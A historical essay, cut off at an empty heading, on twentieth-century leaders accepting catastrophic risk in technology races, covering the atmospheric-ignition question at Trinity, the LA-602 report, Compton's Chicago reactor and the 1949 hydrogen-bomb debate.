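# Historical precedents of accepting catastrophic risk to win strategic technology races

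## The choice these leaders faced

In the atomic, missile and space races of the twentieth century, governments several times went ahead with projects that might have ended in disaster because they feared that a rival would get there first. In an early case, in the summer of 1942, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was studying whether an atomic bomb could work. He met Arthur Compton, head of the Chicago laboratory that was to produce plutonium for the bomb, at a lake in Michigan and told him that its heat might start a reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men agreed that the question needed experiments. They also feared that German scientists were working on the same weapon, and the project continued.

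A warning like that would normally halt a project until someone had checked it, but in 1942 halting looked dangerous too. Compton let the work go on, although he later said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the remark from a 1959 magazine article.

### What made a race strategic

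In a strategic technology race, states hurry to build a technology because they expect whichever state has it first to gain military or political power over the other. Armies always want better tanks soon, but few generals expect a three-month lag in tanks to lose them the war. Some leaders did expect a lag that short in building the atomic bomb to lose them the war.

In the spring of 1942 James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser on the bomb, wrote that if having the weapon in quantity would decide the war, it was critical who had it first, and "Three months' delay might be fatal". He thought a dozen bombs on England might be enough to allow an invasion. But if the military believed that a dozen or two bombs would only supplement ordinary weapons, there was much less need for haste or heavy bets. The Nuclear Museum, which reproduces the passage, says Conant did not expect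 to escape the need for haste so easily. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, copied Conant's views word for word into a report to President Roosevelt. The pace of the project therefore rested on a guess about how much the weapon would matter, which nobody could test in 1942.

To these men, falling behind meant that Hitler would have the bomb and they would not. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, describes how the refugee physicists Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner warned that Germany might win the race and that Hitler would be more than willing to use the bomb. Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft a letter of warning, which reached Roosevelt in October 1939. Roosevelt approved research because he would not risk Hitler alone having such bombs.

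The money came slowly at first, with $6,000 in February 1940, and expectations were modest. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, Compton thought the quickest military use of a chain reaction might be scattering radioactive material from aircraft, which would not be possible before 1943. According to Gosling, Compton's committee ruled out a bomb before 1945.

The mood changed after July 1941, when Bush and Conant saw a British report estimating that a usable bomb was about two years away. The report also reminded them that Germans had discovered fission almost three years earlier, and that a large part of a Berlin research institute had been working on uranium since 1940. "We must do it first," Conant said that September, according to the Nuclear Museum. In March 1942 Roosevelt told Bush that time was "very much of the essence".

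Scientists in the laboratories shared this feeling. The University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* tells how the physicist Alvin Graves turned up at work unexpectedly one morning because the thought that the Nazis were pushing ahead had kept him awake. Very little of this was evidence of how far the Germans had got. Gosling judges that they ended the war little nearer to a bomb than when it began.

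The bomb also promised power after the war. According to CERN Courier, some politicians, including Winston Churchill, wanted the "overwhelming political advantage" of the United States and Britain being the only countries with the bomb, while some scientists wanted to prevent it. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in 1949, and after that each side worried about the other's next weapon.

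Time's *The Atom* reported that Hans Bethe, a physicist who had opposed testing, supplied the deciding argument when President Kennedy was considering whether to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, and he had concluded that the Americans had badly underestimated the latest Soviet explosions. In the race to the Moon, no weapon was directly at stake. The American and Soviet governments were competing for standing in the eyes of other countries, but their deadlines were no less firm.

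### The races in order

The races overlapped, and each built on the one before. Long-range missiles became worth building once hydrogen bombs were light enough for them to carry. The same missiles, with a capsule in place of the warhead, put the first people into orbit.

| Race | Years | How it opened | How it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1939–1945 | Einstein's letter reaches Roosevelt, October 1939 | First test, July 1945; Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 |
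| Hydrogen bomb | 1949–1955 | First Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | First Soviet test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb, November 1955 |
| Missiles | 1953–1962 | Both sides start to plan rockets around hydrogen warheads | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 |
| The Moon | 1961–1969 | Kennedy sets the goal of a landing, May 1961 | Apollo 11 lands, July 1969 |
| Nuclear alert | Throughout the Cold War | American bombers stand ready for take-off around the clock, from the late 1950s | Still in force after the false alarms of 1979–1983 |

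The last row is more a standing condition than a race. Nuclear alert means keeping bombers and missiles ready to leave within minutes, so that a surprise attack cannot destroy them. It belongs with the others because the same fear drove it, though the feared lag was minutes instead of months.

### How large the harm could be

A local accident is a disaster that harms only a site, a crew or a region, and that others can learn from. Examples include a rocket exploding on its pad and a fire inside a spacecraft. People die in such accidents, and engineers then look for the cause and change the design.

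Some accidents of this class reach well beyond the project. These should have a separate name, regional harm, because the victims had no part in the work and often no warning. The American hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954 is the obvious example. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* gives the test's expected force as four to six megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and reports that radioactivity poisoned several hundred people.

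A global catastrophe would kill a large share of humanity or end civilisation, leaving no one able to correct the mistake. Igniting the atmosphere would have been one, and a full nuclear war started by a faulty warning would probably have been another. Such an event differs from a local accident not only in the number of deaths but also because no one could learn from it and try again. Engineers can develop rockets by trial and error because people remain after each failure to study the wreckage. A long run of safe outcomes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since no one would be left to record a catastrophe.

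It also matters whether the people in charge believed their calculations had ruled out a danger or had decided to accept it. Bethe is the clearest case of someone who believed the danger had been ruled out. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan recounts asking him in 1991 whether he had thought about the atmosphere igniting at the first test. Bethe said no. He had worried that the device might fizzle, because he had helped to design a part that could fail.

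In 1962, Kennedy ordered nuclear tests in the atmosphere even though he knew they would spread radioactive fallout, because he thought a Soviet lead would be worse. Unlike Bethe, who was making a claim about physics that could be right or wrong, Kennedy was deciding how much of a real harm to accept, and no calculation could have prevented the fallout.

In practice, the same danger can fall on either side of this line for different people. A physicist who has done the calculations may consider the question settled while the official who approves the work still believes he is gambling. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying. Wiescher and Langanke point out that before the first test nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the theory had no experimental support.

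### Bombs and rockets, briefly

An atomic bomb works by splitting heavy nuclei, a process called fission. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus breaks in two, releases energy and throws out two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a large enough lump, called a critical mass, this chain reaction multiplies until the lump blows itself apart, within around a millionth of a second. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 would release as much energy as about 17,000 tons of TNT.

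Fusion is the joining of light nuclei, such as those of deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they collide hard enough to join only at temperatures of many millions of degrees. A hydrogen bomb therefore contains an atomic bomb, whose fission explosion supplies the heat and pressure that ignite the fusion fuel. The repulsion grows with the charge of the nuclei, so nitrogen, the main gas in air, is much harder to fuse than hydrogen.

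A fusion reaction also dies out if heat escapes faster than the reaction makes it. Bethe (2020), in an essay that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reissued after his death, used this to explain why the sun can sustain fusion but a bomb could not ignite the sea. Radiation leaks out of the sun very slowly because the temperature falls gradually over an immense depth of gas. A bomb under water would heat only a small pocket, which would lose its heat almost at once to the cold water around it.

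The yield of a bomb is the energy of its explosion, measured in thousands of tons of TNT (kilotons) or millions of tons (megatons). According to *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021), the mathematician John von Neumann coined "kiloton" while working on the first bomb. That bomb, exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, yielded about 20 kilotons. The largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, yielded 50 megatons according to Wiescher and Langanke, about 2,500 times as much. *Time* reported 58 megatons soon after the test, but Americans could only estimate Soviet yields from a distance.

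A rocket has to lift its own fuel and tanks, which make up most of its weight. A two-stage rocket is in effect two rockets stacked together. The lower one burns until it is empty and drops away, then the upper engine lights and pushes a much lighter load. The upper engine must never fire early, especially on the ground, when the lower stage's full tanks are directly beneath it.

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. "Ballistic" means that the engines run only for the first few minutes and the warhead then coasts and falls like a thrown stone. The flight between the Soviet Union and the United States takes about half an hour, and nobody can call the missile back.

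### How historians know

The evidence comes from declassified government documents, inquiry board reports, memoirs and interviews, and its quality varies a good deal.

Papers from the time are the best evidence. *Document list*, an online catalogue of Manhattan Project papers, includes a letter of 22 June 1944 from Compton to Bush on fears of a German bomb, which shows how long that fear lasted more reliably than later recollections could. But such papers were released late, and writers disagree about when. Three of the project's scientists explained in a secret report why a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke say the government declassified it in 1979, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives 1973.

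Inquiry boards work while the wreckage and witnesses are still available. The American board that investigated the Apollo 1 fire of January 1967 reported within ten weeks. Soviet commissions did similar work, but their findings mostly stayed secret until the last years of the Soviet Union or later, so accounts of the Soviet cases rely more on people's memories.

Most of the good stories come from recollection, which is the weakest kind of evidence. The main source for the meeting at the lake is Compton's 1956 memoir. Wiescher and Langanke place the meeting in the summer of 1942, with Oppenheimer travelling from Berkeley, while Nautilus says he took a train from Los Alamos in July 1943. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Bethe linked the visit to a remark Teller made at Berkeley, and Seidel (1992), in *The Berkeley summer study*, dates the gathering there to June 1942. The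 guest lists also differ, since Seidel includes the physicist Richard Tolman and *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) does not.

That paper also corrects Teller's account of how tritium came to be proposed as a fusion fuel. The physicist Emil Konopinski suggested it at Berkeley, and Teller wrote in 1955 that this had been "a mere guess". Konopinski described the suggestion himself on a 1986 tape in the Los Alamos archive. The paper concludes that "guess" was not quite right, and that Konopinski probably knew of an experiment done in Michigan before the war.

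Historians can also be too sure of what somebody was thinking. In an interview held by Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history archive, Conant objected to a passage in the official history that described what question was in his mind, asking, "how in the devil did they know that?" He said any one of the group might have insisted that urgency justified the programme. When the interviewer reminded him of his wartime letters to Bush, Conant agreed that those would have value.

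## The calculation that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the air, 1942–1946

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer brought a few theorists, his "luminaries" according to Gosling, to Berkeley to work out how a fission bomb would behave. Edward Teller was more interested in building a hydrogen bomb, which he called the "Super", and while thinking about it he came to the question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air.

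If a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, it might also ignite other materials. In atmospheric ignition, some of the nitrogen in the air would fuse and heat the neighbouring nitrogen enough to fuse as well, so the burning would spread by itself. The hydrogen in sea water raised a similar worry.

Bethe was well placed to answer, because before the war he had worked out how stars get their energy from fusion. He told Horgan that he checked whether two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their electrical repulsion and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller's estimate rested on unjustified assumptions. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, adding that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered Compton with it.

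Oppenheimer did go, and Bethe remembered having his answer ready when Oppenheimer got back to Berkeley. By Bethe's account, the answer soon satisfied both Oppenheimer and Teller. But before the bomb was ready, nobody did the experiments that Oppenheimer and Compton had wanted.

Stopping would not have been a complete answer either. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that if Teller had been right, a secret German test could have destroyed the world just as well as an American one. (It would also have been the one secret worth giving away.)

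### What the physicists knew at Trinity

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a theorist whom Bethe described as a very good calculator. The two apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, but historians know that report only from references elsewhere. The surviving calculation, which almost every account relies on, dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. The reasoning before the test was probably much the same, but historians can't confirm this without the 1943 report.

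By July 1945 the subject had become a joke. Enrico Fermi, the project's leading experimental physicist, offered to take bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe thought a few people may have accepted. He said Fermi made the offer to relieve the tension and never believed in the danger.

Conant, watching the test from a distance, had expected a quick flash, but the light lasted for what felt like seconds. His first thought was that something had gone wrong and the bomb had ignited the atmosphere, which people had been joking about a few minutes earlier.

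Some writers doubt that the question was as settled as Bethe claimed. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that Fermi did not share Bethe's certainty and that the physicists were more worried than they later admitted. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment reproduced in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), doesn't accept all of Ellsberg's argument but thinks it shows that the idea of igniting the air could not quite be dismissed as nonsense in 1945. He also suspects that Bethe was thoroughly sick of the subject by 1991 and played down the effort that had gone into it. According to the Los Alamos anniversary article *The Berkeley summer study*, the worry lingered until the test despite Bethe's proof.

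On 31 October 1945, three and a half months after Trinity, Teller wrote to Fermi about the Super and addressed the objection that it might ignite the air. He said there was "not the remotest possibility" of that, and added that in his opinion "the risks were greater when the first atomic bomb was tested", because the conclusions at that time had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

That is a remarkable statement from the man who raised the question, but Teller had a motive. He was promoting the Super, and expressing some doubt about Trinity in hindsight made his present certainty look better. *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, quotes another passage of the same letter, where Teller argues that if a hydrogen bomb is possible, nobody can prevent it, only delay it by some years.

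### Bridgman's objection

The question arose again in early 1946, when the US Navy was preparing to explode atomic bombs among a fleet of old ships in the Pacific, at least one of them under water. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, wrote to Bethe to ask whether the explosion might start a reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the form of the argument. He wrote that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what happens "when we push far into new territory", and that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak.

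Bridgman was mainly afraid that the public would one day learn how weak the evidence for safety had been and turn against science altogether. He did not really expect the world to end. The director of Los Alamos forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the bomb project, but it doesn't seem to have changed the test plans.

Bethe answered such worries in public that March, in the article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later reissued. His main argument was that a bomb cannot make the air hot enough to ignite. The active metal sits inside a much heavier mass of casing, reflector and firing gear, which absorbs the heat, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at 20 million degrees, Bethe noted, a reaction between hydrogen and carbon takes millions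 of years to use up the carbon, about a hundred trillion times too slow to cause an explosion.

He also denied that he was extrapolating dangerously. He argued that theory can fail at energies higher than anyone has tried, but that a bomb heats the air to energies below those laboratories used every day, where the theory had always held up. The obvious risk was a resonance, an energy at which a reaction suddenly becomes much more likely. Even when he assumed the strongest possible resonance, his result was many powers of ten short of ignition. He still wanted a new, detailed study before anyone tested an improved bomb.

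### How the 1946 report works

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin finished their report, Los Alamos LA-602, on 14 August 1946. Bethe had argued that the air would never get hot enough to ignite, but they assumed that it did and examined whether the fire would spread.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) deliberately overstated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain. If a nuclear reaction could not spread through the air under those assumptions, it could not spread through the real atmosphere.

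Fusion in the air would die out if heat escaped faster than the reaction produced it, so the physicists had to calculate both rates at each temperature.

Nitrogen was the main concern because oxygen and the other gases in air have much more stable nuclei and would yield little energy. The most dangerous outcome when two nitrogen nuclei fuse is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which fly apart with a combined energy of 17.7 MeV. An MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit used for the energy of single particles. Bethe remembered Teller talking in 1942 about a reaction that produces oxygen and carbon, which would release less. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumes that every fusion of two nitrogen nuclei releases 17.7 MeV.

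They also had to know how often the nuclei would fuse, which nobody had measured. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns. They estimated about 2 barns from the physical size of a nitrogen nucleus and assumed that every collision led to fusion. Real nuclei usually fuse less often, because they often bounce off each other or swap a particle or two instead.

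With those choices the gain is a short sum:

energy gained per nucleus per second = ½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross-section, and v is the average speed at which the nuclei approach each other. The formula includes a half because each reaction uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, which is over 100 billion degrees, the nuclei meet at about 6 per cent of the speed of light. Each nucleus would fuse within about seven microseconds, and the energy gain is roughly 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond.

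"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" does the calculation in two ways. The first keeps the reaction cross-section, the effective target size, at 2 barns however slowly the nuclei are moving, which is a very pessimistic assumption. The second allows for the electrical repulsion between nuclei. Nuclei with less than about 8.5 MeV of energy can get through this barrier only by quantum tunnelling, which becomes very rare as the energy falls.

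"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also examined whether fragments of the first reactions could set off more. Fast neutrons and alpha particles were known to react with nitrogen, but the measured cross sections were at most about an eighth of a barn, far too small to matter compared with 2 barns. The paper also considered hydrogen, in case the heat of a bomb over the ocean raised great clouds of steam, and found that it could not add enough reactions either.

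At these temperatures the atoms have separated into nuclei and free electrons, and the nuclei lose some of their energy to the electrons in collisions. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off an X-ray. Physicists call this radiation bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is so transparent to X-rays that they escape, carrying away heat that came from the nuclei.

The rate of energy loss depends on the temperature of the electrons, which stay a good deal cooler than the nuclei. The authors calculated the temperature at which electrons would radiate energy as fast as they gained it from the nuclei, and from that the loss at each temperature of the nuclei.

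"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) defines the safety factor as the ratio of the energy burning air would lose to the energy it would produce. Above 1, the reaction dies out. At lower temperatures, with tunnelling taken into account, the loss was thousands of times the gain. As the temperature rose, the nuclei fused more readily and the ratio shrank, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. The paper calls this the disquieting feature of its result.

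The factor of 1.6 is inversely proportional to the nitrogen cross-section, so a cross-section of 1 barn instead of the assumed 2 would double the factor to 3.2. Later measurements put the true value below 1 barn, so this assumption alone understated the factor by at least a factor of two, and other assumptions also exaggerated the danger. Nobody had those measurements in 1946, however, and underestimating the cross-section by less than a factor of two would have eliminated the margin at that temperature.

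**The volume.** Such an error would still not have been enough, because a bomb would have to heat a great deal of air to that temperature at once. An alpha particle from the reaction would travel about 57 metres before giving up its energy. In a smaller ball of hot air, most of the alphas would escape and warm the cold air outside, and the fire would starve. (If oxygen and carbon came out instead, they would stop within about 7 metres, but those reactions release less energy, so the safety factor is larger.)

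A ball of air 57 metres in radius contains about 3 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei. Heating it to 10 MeV would take all the energy from the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, more than 25,000 megatons, with none wasted. The Trinity bomb fissioned little more than one kilogram. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* also estimates that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, because the rest turns into radiation. By that estimate, Trinity was about a hundred million times too weak.

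The Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, caused more concern. Deuterium radiates poorly because its nuclei carry so little charge, so more of the bomb's energy might go into the air.

In a much larger ball of hot air, opaque enough to trap some of the X-rays, the electrons would cool faster, because an X-ray that meets a very fast electron on its way out takes energy from the electron and carries it off. This is a form of Compton scattering, named after Arthur Compton, to whom Oppenheimer had taken the problem. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that this loss would quench a spreading wave of fire over a distance that was tiny compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

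The authors were less confident on the paper's last page than in its abstract. The quenching argument holds for a simple flat wave of fire, but they conceded a distant possibility that the air might burn in some "less simple mode". They also noted that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might cause contamination and ground shock on a world-wide scale. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wrote that the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

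This doesn't really conflict with Bethe's article of five months earlier, because the missing measurements mattered at 10 MeV and Bethe's argument doesn't involve energies near that. For the air to burn, the physicists would have had to be wrong about the balance between energy gain and loss, and also wrong by a factor of roughly 100,000 about the temperature a bomb can produce.

The project's official secret history, written soon after the war, similarly concluded that "science and common sense" ruled out igniting the atmosphere, but allowed that the "philosophic possibility of destroying the earth" remained.

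### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for the magazine *The American Weekly* in 1959, and does not appear in LA-602. In a passage reproduced by Inside Science, she wrote that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth proved to be more than about three in a million. By her account, calculation then gave a slightly lower figure, "and the project continued".

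If this account is accurate, one scientist decided what probability of ending the world was acceptable, compared it with an estimate and gave permission to proceed.

Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that the probability she reported had never existed, because ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". By Bethe's account, Compton had not seen the calculations.

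There are good reasons to side with Bethe about the number. The 1946 calculation produced a ratio of heat lost to heat gained, and there is no obvious way to turn a ratio of 1.6 into three chances in a million. The 1943 report might have contained a probability, but it would be strange for the later version to leave it out. It is also suspicious that the answer fell just under a limit Compton had supposedly set in advance. Perhaps Compton told Buck how small a chance he could have accepted and said that the calculations had reassured him, and she combined the two, though this is only a guess.

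People have nonetheless kept repeating the figure, sometimes in a different form. Horgan's own note on the interview gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe's denial is harder to accept as a description of 1942. He wrote "simply impossible" in 1976, with thirty years of data behind him. He described what he found at Berkeley as "incredibly unlikely", and the phrase in the 1946 paper was "unreasonable to expect". Whether the nitrogen in the air could burn was a matter of physical fact, not chance, but the people deciding in 1945 did not know the answer for certain, even if nobody ever put a sound number on their uncertainty. Whether three in a million would have been small enough, had it been the true figure, is a separate question, covered in the later comparison of odds.

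### Checking it again

The further work that LA-602 called for took place in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge, the project's uranium laboratory in Tennessee, built an accelerator to measure how nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, was not told directly why anyone wanted them. He and his colleagues found that fusion was less likely than assumed in the 1946 report.

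Teller also sought a second opinion in 1951, before the first test of a full-scale hydrogen bomb, by having the physicist Gregory Breit redo the whole problem from first principles. According to Wellerstein, who brought this to light in his comment to Horgan, Breit's group found some better ways to approach the problem and came to essentially the same conclusion. Wellerstein doubts that Teller expected danger, but Teller evidently thought the question worth asking again before exploding a bomb several hundred times as powerful as Trinity.

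The discussion then lapsed until November 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the sea, and he cited Buck's figure of three in a million as though it were an established estimate. Bethe's denial was his reply to this article. Dudley conceded some points and turned to a different reaction in sea water. The *Bulletin*'s editor then closed the correspondence, joking that another reply from Bethe might start a chain reaction that nobody could contain.

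The government took the trouble to check. At its request Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, had his staff run the problem on their own bomb-design programs, and Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported the results to Washington two days before Christmas. He was plainly irritated. The calculation itself was a serious one, and it used the same trick of exaggerating as in 1946, only more so:

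- For the air, the Livermore physicists made the nitrogen target five times its physical size above the electrical barrier and kept it at a full barn far below, where real nuclei almost never fuse. They set off a 375-megaton source in a fraction of a microsecond. The fire went out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the source.
- For the sea, they assumed more than a hundred times as much deuterium as sea water contains and a 500-megaton source. The burning added 0.006 per cent. It failed to spread even through pure heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium.

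Batzel also argued, without relying on cross-sections, that air doesn't hold enough fuel to keep itself hot. Air is so thin that even if all the nitrogen in a volume of it burned, the temperature would stay below 1,500 electronvolts once the energy was shared between the gas and its radiation. Over 99 per cent of that energy would be in the radiation. Nitrogen nuclei need several thousand times 1,500 electronvolts to overcome their electrical repulsion.

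His references also settle the disputed release date of LA-602, which he gives as 2 February 1973.

Two of the Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published the full treatment in 1979 as *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading detonation "under any circumstances". They also turned the question round and asked what it would take. The oceans would need twenty times their actual deuterium, and then an explosion of 20 million megatons to light them. (Wellerstein's comment gives 200 million. The bomb is out of reach either way.)

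### Accepted or removed?

Physicists now know that the first atomic bomb could not have ignited the air, so those who went ahead in 1945 were not taking a real risk of that. It is harder to judge what people were justified in believing at the time.

Most of the physicists' work served to rule out a danger. Someone suggested a possible disaster, and the best theorists available examined it and found solid physical reasons why it couldn't happen. Ord credits them for taking Teller's concern seriously, since other teams might have dismissed it. He objects that secrecy kept anyone outside the project from reviewing the calculation, and that the people doing it badly wanted the bomb to work. Ord would have set up a second group to study the problem independently, or a "red team" to argue against going ahead. He also mentions the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, when physicists of the same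 calibre badly miscalculated the yield because of an error about lithium.

The race influenced the decision to go ahead without experiments to check the theory. An accelerator that could do them was not available until the 1950s, and no one suggested delaying the bomb that long. The project's leaders therefore accepted a small chance that the theory was wrong somewhere. Bethe's low-temperature argument made that chance much smaller but did not eliminate it, and some of the physicists said so in writing after the test.

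Compton knew of the concern that the bomb might ignite the air, and Conant's fright at Trinity makes clear that he did too. Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with civilian leaders in Washington, and nothing suggests that Roosevelt or Truman heard about it. Physicists who thought the danger was nonsense understandably would not have troubled a president with it, but Compton took it seriously, at least in 1942, and seems to have regarded the decision as his own to make.

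Hitler was the head of government who did hear something similar. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction could be controlled with certainty or might continue unchecked. Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that "the earth under his rule might be transformed into a glowing star". At other times Hitler joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire, though he would not live to see it.

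Speer's story deserves some caution. He published it more than 25 years later, after serving twenty years in prison for war crimes, and he had a strong motive to portray himself as reasonable. He wasn't a physicist, so Hitler heard a layman's version of a conversation. The danger in the story was also a fission reaction that would not stop, not burning nitrogen.

Speer doesn't claim that Hitler turned down the bomb to save the planet, though some people have concluded that from the story. In his account, Hitler had already gathered that there was little to gain from the work. Inside Science attributes the German retreat mainly to logistics. The comparison of rivals covers how far the Germans had got.

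### The reactor under the stadium

Compton made another decision in 1942 that looks more like accepting a risk. Fermi's team at the Chicago laboratory was to build the first reactor, a large pile of graphite and uranium, to show that a chain reaction could sustain itself. The planned site was in the woods outside the city, but construction there fell behind. Fermi proposed building the reactor on campus instead, in a squash court under the stands of the football stadium, and Compton agreed.

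Compton did not ask Robert Hutchins, the university's president and nominally his superior. In his 1956 memoir, he explained that he thought Hutchins was in no position to judge the physics and would have had to say no for the sake of the university's welfare. Compton believed that would have been the wrong answer.

The danger from Fermi's reactor was real, unlike the danger of igniting the atmosphere. An uncontrolled chain reaction could have wrecked the reactor and spread radioactive material through a crowded part of Chicago, and the people living nearby did not know the reactor was there. But Fermi understood the process very well. The reaction would grow slowly enough for people to control, he had cadmium rods that could shut it down by absorbing neutrons, and he increased it in small steps, checking his predictions against the instruments at each one.

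On 2 December 1942 the group "stood tensely watching", according to a 1954 *New York Times* article (in the archive file *Publications; Correspondence and Clippings*). The instruments clicked faster and faster, as Fermi had predicted. He let the reactor reach about half a watt and then shut it down.

Compton treated the two decisions quite differently, though they came within months of each other. He wanted proof that the bomb would not end the world, and said he would rather lose the war than take that chance. For the danger to part of Chicago, he relied on Fermi's judgement and his own, and weighed the risk against the months they would lose by delaying.

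## The hydrogen bomb: Truman's decision of 1950 and the Castle Bravo test of 1954

Teller had been promoting the hydrogen bomb since 1942, and it became a question for the president in the autumn of 1949. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. The news came at a bad moment. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* recounts that communists had taken over Czechoslovakia in 1948, the Russians had blockaded the land routes to Berlin, and Mao Zedong's army had captured Peking early in 1949.

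The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the five civilians who had run American bomb-making since 1947, reviewed their whole programme. The biggest question was whether to develop the Super, a hydrogen bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. They told Truman that this question "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission", in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

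### The advisers' answer

The commissioners had first consulted their scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, and the committee reported that none of them would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

Part of the committee's objection was technical. Designers would almost certainly need tritium to ignite deuterium with a fission bomb, and reactors make tritium with neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs. Calculations could not settle whether the fuel would ignite, so designers would need at least one full-scale test explosion, and possibly many. Even so, the committee judged that a concerted effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years".

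The committee objected more strongly to what the Super would be used for. Once designers know how to ignite deuterium, they can make the explosion as large as they like by adding more of it, and deuterium is cheap. The committee expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as the existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles. Hardly any military target is that big, so using the weapon would mean killing enormous numbers of civilians.

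These men supported other nuclear weapons. In the same report they asked for more uranium and plutonium, atomic weapons for use on the battlefield, and work on "boosters", fission bombs that a little fusion fuel makes stronger.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex saying that it "should never be produced". Conant, who had warned in 1942 that three months' delay might be fatal, drafted it. To the argument that the Russians might build one first, the six replied that an American Super would not deter them from trying, and that America's large stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super about as well as another Super could. They also thought it far from certain that the Russians would have one within ten years. That is hard to reconcile with their own estimate of five years for the United States, given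 that the Russians had just built an atomic bomb sooner than most American officials expected.

Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex, which called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light". They nonetheless wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet reply. Under their proposal, Truman would invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. Nobody could be sure of a design without exploding it, and instruments could probably detect the explosion, so the United States would find out if another country was close to breaking the pledge. The proposal was more practical than its moral language suggests, and American aircraft had picked up debris from the Soviet atomic test only weeks earlier.

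The report was used against Oppenheimer in 1954, when the AEC held hearings on whether he could keep his security clearance. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, asked whether the annex had opposed only a crash programme. "No. It opposed the program," Oppenheimer said. Robb also pressed him on his claim that the advisers had been surprisingly unanimous. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, the adviser absent from the meeting, had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect of pursuing the bomb but could not conclude that the country should refrain.

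### The case for building it

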